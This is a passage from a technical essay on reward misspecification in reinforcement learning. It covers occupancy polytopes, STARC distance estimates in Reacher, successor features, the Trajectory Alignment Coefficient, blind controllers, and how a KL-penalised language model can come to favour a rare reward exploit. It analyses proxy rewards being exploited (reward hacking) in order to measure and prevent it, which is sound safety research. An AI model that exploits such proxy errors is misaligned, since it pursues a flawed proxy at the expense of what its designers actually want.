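The two-state environment has only four state-action pairs, so we can write out its polytope in full. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, and its polytope can have a corner for each. The flow constraints still describe that polytope with only 40 variables and 10 equations. A large number of states is harder to handle than a large number of policies. If 11 numbers describe a robot arm's state and we round each to one of ten values, there are $10^{11}$ states, and a single occupancy measure has too many entries for most computers to store.

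### Many corners, few constraints

The exponential number of policies that worried Karwowski and colleagues isn't an obstacle to computing their method exactly, because neither the projection nor a step of steepest ascent needs a list of policies. To find the direction of steepest ascent at a point $\eta$, one looks for the vector $t$ closest to the proxy reward among those that satisfy

$$\sum_a t(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, t(s',a') \ \text{ for every state } s, \qquad t(s,a) \ge 0 \ \text{ wherever } \eta(s,a) = 0.$$

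The equations keep the path within the flow constraints, and the inequalities stop it from making any entry negative. This is a convex quadratic problem with one variable per state-action pair, so a standard solver can handle thousands of pairs. Skalse and colleagues, whose STARC distances can use the same projection, note that exact computation takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The full path may still have many segments, which is a different obstacle from the one Karwowski and colleagues name.

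Moving between corners doesn't require listing them all either. Luo and Pappas show that a corner on the trade-off curve between several objectives has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours on that curve. This bound is 30 in the environment with a million policies.

### Estimating visits from runs

When there are too many states to list, one can estimate a policy's discounted visits by averaging them over many runs. Karwowski and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates, but the noise affects some calculations more than others. In the two-state environment, an agent that leaves A with probability $\tfrac13$ and then stays in B has an average discounted time in B of $\tfrac12$, with a standard deviation of 0.39 between runs. The average of 100 runs is off by about 0.04. The error in an estimated return depends on how much the return varies between runs, not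 on the number of states.

Distances between occupancy measures are much harder to estimate. Suppose there are so many states that no state-action pair ever occurs twice, within a run or across runs. With $n$ runs from each of two policies, the estimated distance between them is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\gamma^2)}},$$

whatever the policies are. For 1,000 runs at $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.32, even if both batches of runs came from the same policy. The stopping rule divides the gain in proxy return by this distance. If the real distance is smaller, the ratio comes out too low and training stops too early.

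Karwowski and colleagues also suggest solving a linear system for the occupancy measure. Let $T$ turn visits to state-action pairs into visits to the next states, and let $\Pi$ divide the visits to each state among its actions. Then

$$\eta = (I - \gamma\,\Pi T)^{-1}\,\Pi\, p_0.$$

(The printed formula omits $\gamma$, but without it the matrix has no inverse.) This approach removes the sampling noise but brings back one unknown per state-action pair.

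### Estimating ratios with a classifier

Computing a penalty for departing from a reference policy requires only the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's at each state-action pair that occurs. Liu and colleagues estimate this ratio with a discriminator, a neural network trained to predict which of the two policies a pair came from. If both policies supply equally many pairs and the network's probabilities are correct, the odds it gives that a pair came from the new policy equal the ratio.

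They prove that the average error in the ratio shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The average weights pairs by how often the reference policy visits them, so it gives little weight to the rare pairs that matter most for the penalty. In the earlier example, the reference policy visited a pair once in 10,000 steps, and the true ratio was 1,000. If the discriminator estimates 100, the average error rises by only 0.09, but the pair's contribution to the chi-squared divergence falls from 100 to 1 and most of the penalty disappears.

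Liu and colleagues found no visits outside the reference policy's range in their pandemic and glucose simulations. They caution that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to represent rare events. A low estimated divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stayed within the checked range.

### Storing feature totals for each action

Successor features, the feature totals counted from a given state and action, satisfy

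$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \psi^\pi(s',a'),$$

which is the usual equation for a policy's value with a vector of features in place of the reward. A neural network can therefore learn them with standard methods. For any weights $w$, the product $w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, so evaluating the policy under a new reward needs no further training.

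Successor features also cover actions that the policy itself never takes, which makes it possible to combine stored policies. With the features "leaves A" and "stays in B", two policies in the two-state environment have these totals:

| Starting with | Stay in both states | Cycle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| A-stay | $(0, 0)$ | $(\tfrac23, 0)$ |
| A-go | $(1, 1)$ | $(\tfrac43, 0)$ |
| B-stay | $(0, 2)$ | $(\tfrac13, 1)$ |
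| B-go | $(0, 0)$ | $(\tfrac23, 0)$ |

Under the true reward $R_0$, which has weights $(0,1)$, both policies earn 0 from A. But if the agent chooses, in each state, the action with the highest value in either column, it goes from A to B and stays there, which earns 1. This method is called generalised policy improvement, and with exact successor features it never does worse than the best stored policy.

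Learned successor features are approximate. If the equation above has an error of at most $\epsilon$ for a given feature at every pair, the error in that feature's total can be as large as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the total.

### A policy for every weighting

A designer who doesn't yet know how to weigh the features would benefit from storing a set of policies that includes an optimal one for any weights. Storing only the best policy for each feature isn't enough. In an example from *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026), three actions have rewards $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$ on two objectives. With equal weights, the third action earns 0.6, while any mixture of the other two earns 0.5.

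The set of stored policies has to cover every corner of the feature polytope. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* proves the corresponding result for a planner that must reserve some first actions before learning the weights, such as a logistics terminal that books departure bays before it knows how customers value time against fuel. The same argument applies to stored policies. If the set omits a corner and every weight lies between $-1$ and 1, the worst loss is the distance from that corner to the nearest mixture of stored policies, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. In the two-state environment, the corners are $(0,0)$ for always staying, $(1,1)$ for settling in B and $(\tfrac43,0)$ for cycling. Omitting the policy that settles in B can lose up to 1, and omitting either of the others can lose up to $\tfrac43$.

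The number of corners becomes an obstacle in large state spaces. If an agent makes 20 independent yes-or-no choices and a separate feature records each one, the feature polytope has over a million corners. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* proves that checking whether a menu is sufficient is coNP-complete in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. For a fixed number of features, checking takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient menu is still NP-complete with two or more features. The paper's algorithm for finding the smallest menu takes time exponential only in the number of corners, so it is practical when there are few corners.

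A Pareto front is often smaller than a full covering set. It contains only the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, such as settling in B and cycling in the example. The front is sufficient if every weight is positive. But a penalty of 1.1 for leaving A makes it optimal to always stay there, which is not on the front. Luo and Pappas also consider preferences that are not weighted sums. If a person's satisfaction is any function that increases with each of $K$ totals, some best policy is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies from the front.

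Wang asks how much data such a set of policies requires. The learner knows $m$ reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and a simulator returns a random next state for any pair it asks about. To be within $\epsilon$ of the best return for every weighted average of these rewards, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}\,\min\{|S|,\ \log(em)\}$$

samples, up to other logarithmic factors. Additional objectives are therefore cheap. Going from 10 to 1,000 raises the last factor from 3.3 to 7.9, provided there are at least that many states. But the bound still grows with the number of state-action pairs. With a million states, ten actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the fraction alone is $2.5 \times 10^{16}$. This is the requirement for an arbitrary environment, and practical methods rely on similar states behaving similarly.

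### What an omitted feature hides

Suppose there are two ways of going from A to B, and one of them breaks a vase. The features "leaves A" and "stays in B" don't record which way the agent takes, so careful and careless policies that settle in B both have the totals $(1,1)$. No comparison in feature space can distinguish these policies, even though their true returns are 1 and $-1$ if people value the vase at 2. In the full polytope, the proxy is now maximised along an edge with a careful policy at one end and a careless one at the other, and the optimiser may end up at either.

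If the true reward is $w \cdot \phi + u$, where $u$ is the part the features can't express, then a comparison of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ based only on the features leaves out $u \cdot (\eta^\pi - \eta^{\pi'})$. This term can be as large as $2\max|u|/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an omitted effect of only 0.01 per step can change the comparison by as much as 2.

One partial check on the features is to show people pairs of runs with nearly equal feature totals. If people clearly prefer one run, the features are missing something they care about. But this works only if the runs include the relevant behaviour. If every run takes the careful route, for example, the comparisons won't show whether people care about the vase.

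### Estimating STARC in the Reacher task

STARC's guarantees cover finite environments, but sampling can also estimate the distance in continuous ones. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional state and a 2-dimensional action. They removed shaping by value-adjusted levelling with the uniformly random policy. For large environments, they propose training a neural network to estimate that policy's value, then using random transitions to estimate the lengths of the levelled rewards and the distance between them.

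The true reward in this test depended on the arm's distance from a target and penalised large actions. The other four rewards were a shaped copy of the true reward, its negative, a version that added a less important second target, and a random reward.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Angle implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 53° |
| Second target | 1.26 | 78° |
| Random | 1.38 | 87° |
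| Negative | 1.71 | 117° |

The ranking is as expected, but the distances are far off. The shaped copy orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, so its distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That explains why the estimate for the shaped copy is too high, but not why the estimate for the negative reward is below the correct distance of 2. A better explanation is that independent noise in two vectors moves the angle between them towards 90 degrees. If the noise in each vector is about as strong as the signal, the cosine shrinks by about half. Here a cosine of 1 became 0.60 and $-1$ became $-0.46$.

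Users of this method could include a shaped copy and a negative of the reward as controls, since their correct distances are known. Without these controls, an estimated distance of 0.9 could mean a perfect proxy or a poor one. In Reacher, if the cosine for the second target shrank by a factor similar to that of the controls, its real angle would be between about 62 and 70 degrees.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest building a simpler environment and computing the fixed policy's value there. This still removes shaping but not next-state redistribution, because redistribution preserves the average reward only under the original transition probabilities.

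### Ranking a sample of runs

Another option is to check whether a reward ranks a sample of runs as people do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Of the pairs of runs that people have compared, let $P$ be the number that the reward ranks the same way and $Q$ the number that it ranks the opposite way. Let $X_0$ be the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number that tie only in the human ranking. The coefficient is

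$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

which ranges from $-1$ for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It doesn't require a true reward function, and shaping doesn't affect it as long as the runs in each pair have the same starting distribution. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes it as a score for a reward and a discount factor together, because changing the discount factor can change the ranking.

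Under $R_0$, the returns of four runs in the two-state environment are 0 for always staying, 1 for settling in B immediately, 0 for cycling, and $\tfrac12$ for waiting a step before settling in B.

| Bonus $b$ | Proxy's ranking, best first | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | stay, wait then settle, settle, cycle | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | settle, wait then settle, cycle, stay | 0.91 |
| 2 | settle, cycle, wait then settle, stay | 0.55 |
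| 4 | cycle, settle, wait then settle, stay | 0.18 |

The coefficient shows the problem with the penalty of 1.1, which seemed fairly harmless from its angle of 31 degrees. But the bonuses of 0.1 and 2 would have had the same score without the run that waits. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using runs with qualitatively different behaviour, because runs from one region may not reveal errors elsewhere. In their test environment, a small grid where an agent must find food and water, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

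In another experiment, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The human ranking in this experiment came from the task's own performance measure, so the result shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking is correct.

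Other researchers have since used the coefficient to evaluate learned rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces a method that reached 0.63 for a simulated humanoid learning to stand, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the method reached 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the best alternative.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for learning a reward without running the environment. Language models first propose a few features. The method then samples random points in a box of feature totals, each representing an imagined run, and a person or another model picks the better of two points. Many of these points lie outside the feature polytope, so no policy could produce them, but the choices still constrain the reward weights.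 In one insulin task, where a language model made the choices from a realistic description of the goal, the learned reward scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. In one traffic task, the score fell from 0.27 to about zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated these rewards on 500 runs because training policies was too expensive and finding optimal ones was intractable. They see it as an advantage that the coefficient depends on the ranking of all runs, not just the highest-ranked ones. This is also its main weakness when someone will optimise the reward. Suppose a proxy ranks 499 runs perfectly but puts the worst run at the top. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are then in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 0.992. Their evaluation runs came from agents training on the true reward, which have no reason to look for ways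 to exploit the learned one.

### Policies that reach only part of the polytope

So far, the agent could choose its action probabilities separately in every state. Suppose instead that it can't tell A from B and has no memory. It must then leave both states with the same probability $p$. Müller and Montúfar call such an agent a blind controller. Its occupancy measures satisfy

$$x_{\text{A-stay}}\; x_{\text{B-go}} = x_{\text{A-go}}\; x_{\text{B-stay}},$$

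which describes a curve through the triangle from always staying to cycling. They prove that a limit on behaviour in a single state keeps the achievable set a polytope. For example, "leave A at most half the time" means $x_{\text{A-go}} \le x_{\text{A-stay}}$. Constraints that tie several states together generally become polynomial equations or inequalities, and the set can curve.

The blind agent's true return is $2p(1-p)/(1+2p)$. It is zero at both ends of the curve and peaks at 0.27 when $p \approx 0.37$, so the best policy has to randomise. The proxy $R_b$ is also less reliable for the blind agent. With the full triangle available, cycling is optimal under $R_b$ only when the bonus is at least 3, but for the blind agent a bonus of 0.6 is enough, because it can't collect the bonus and then settle.

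This produces a Goodhart drop before the path reaches a boundary. Suppose the bonus is 1 and training starts at $p = 0.1$. The proxy return rises until $p = 1$, but the true return climbs from 0.15 to 0.27 and then falls to zero. The curve causes this fall, since the path stays inside the triangle until the very end. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule still works, because the theorem behind it applies to any two policies. With small steps and the exact angle of 37 degrees, it stops at $p \approx 0.37$, where the true return peaks. On other curves, the proxy gain per unit of distance may fall and later recover. The rule can then stop too early, but it still prevents a drop.

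On a curved set, an optimiser can also get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Under the reward $(1,0,0,2)$, always staying earns 2 and cycling earns $\tfrac43$. A blind agent that starts with $p$ above 0.62 and makes small improvements ends up cycling. Müller and Montúfar bound the number of such stopping points, which is generally at most $|S|+2$ for a blind agent with two actions. Finding the best memoryless policy under partial observation is NP-hard in general.

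Memory also matters when the agent cannot see the state, although it adds no occupancy measures when the agent can. A blind agent that remembers whether it has moved can go once and then stay, which raises its best true return from 0.27 to 1. One can treat the contents of a limited memory as part of the state, but this enlarges the state space.

A neural-network policy similarly links the action probabilities in different states, because one set of weights determines them all. The occupancy measures it can achieve therefore might not form a convex set. Choosing randomly between several networks at the start of each run makes every weighted average of their occupancy measures achievable, but requires storing all the networks.

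STARC's upper bound on regret still holds when policies are restricted, because it covers every pair of policies, but its lower bound can fail. For example, if an agent always leaves A and can choose only what to do in B, then $R_0$ and $R_2$ rank all its policies identically, even though the two reward functions are 61 degrees apart.

### Continuous states and actions

In a continuous environment, the occupancy measure is a distribution over infinitely many state-action pairs. Returns are still linear in it, but Skalse and colleagues' proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and Müller and Montúfar leave the continuous case open. One difficulty is that different measures of a reward's size can now differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 1, and a proxy is wrong by 1 on an interval of width 0.0001 and correct elsewhere. The largest error is 1,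 while the root-mean-square error is 0.01. Narrowing the interval brings the root-mean-square error as close to 0 as desired, but if the agent can find the interval and stay there, the proxy is still wrong by 1 at every step.

### High dimensions and weak bounds

The forum commenter who had worked on the power-seeking theorems raised two further objections to the geometric approach. Two randomly chosen rewards are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the geometry predicts Goodhart drops as the general case only if rewards are random. The commenter called that assumption extremely dubious. The cosine of the angle between random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so the angle is typically within about 10 degrees of perpendicular with 10 states and 4 actions, and within 1.5 degrees with 512 states.

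But designers don't pick proxies at random. If a proxy is the true reward plus an unrelated error of the same length, its angle to the true reward is about 45 degrees in any large number of dimensions. The size of the error relative to the reward determines the angle, so a large environment doesn't by itself push a proxy towards 90 degrees.

The commenter also pointed out that general regret bounds are very weak. The best of them limit the loss to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference between the two rewards, the same amount that the earlier bound on true improvement subtracts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.5 at a single pair makes this bound 100, which is the largest possible return. Such an error is hard to rule out in a large environment. No bound that uses only the largest error can be much better. Suppose an agent chooses at the start between two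 places, one worth 0.2 per step and the other worth 0, and then stays there permanently. Errors just above 0.1 can reverse their order, and the agent then loses 0.2 at every later step. A better guarantee requires information about the environment or about where the errors are.

### Language models

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses. For a fixed prompt, the model's probabilities for these responses are a point in a polytope with one corner per response. The geometry still applies but, as the same commenter suspected, training follows a different path from steepest ascent.

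When a developer trains with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's proxy reward, and rescales. Suppose one exploit has an original probability of one in a million, all other responses have the same proxy reward, and the exploit's is higher by $g$. The exploit makes up 2% of responses at $g/\beta = 10$ and 98% at $g/\beta = 18$. Steepest ascent would instead raise its probability at a steady rate from the start. With the penalty, an exploit can stay rare over a wide range of penalty strengths and then make up most responses as the penalty weakens further, without the path reaching any boundary.

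Karwowski and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true reward of language models did rise and then fall. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more data. The experiments don't show that the boundaries of a polytope cause this pattern.

Comparing two reward models is easier than predicting the path. If a response ends the task, potential shaping can only add a number that depends on the prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average reward removes it. Suppose the true rewards of two responses are 9 and 8 for an easy prompt and 2 and 1 for a hard one, and a proxy gives the same responses 8 and 9, and 1 and 2. The raw correlation is 0.96, because both rewards are higher on the easy prompt. After subtracting the averages it is $-1$, because the proxy gives the worse response a higher reward on each prompt. This correction isn't enough for an agent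 that holds a long conversation, because its responses affect which prompts come next.

Liu and colleagues tested their robust method with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They compared it with an ensemble, which combines several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference model's true reward, and its worst-case return was lower than the robust method's. Models trained on similar data can overrate the same response, and averaging them doesn't remove that error.
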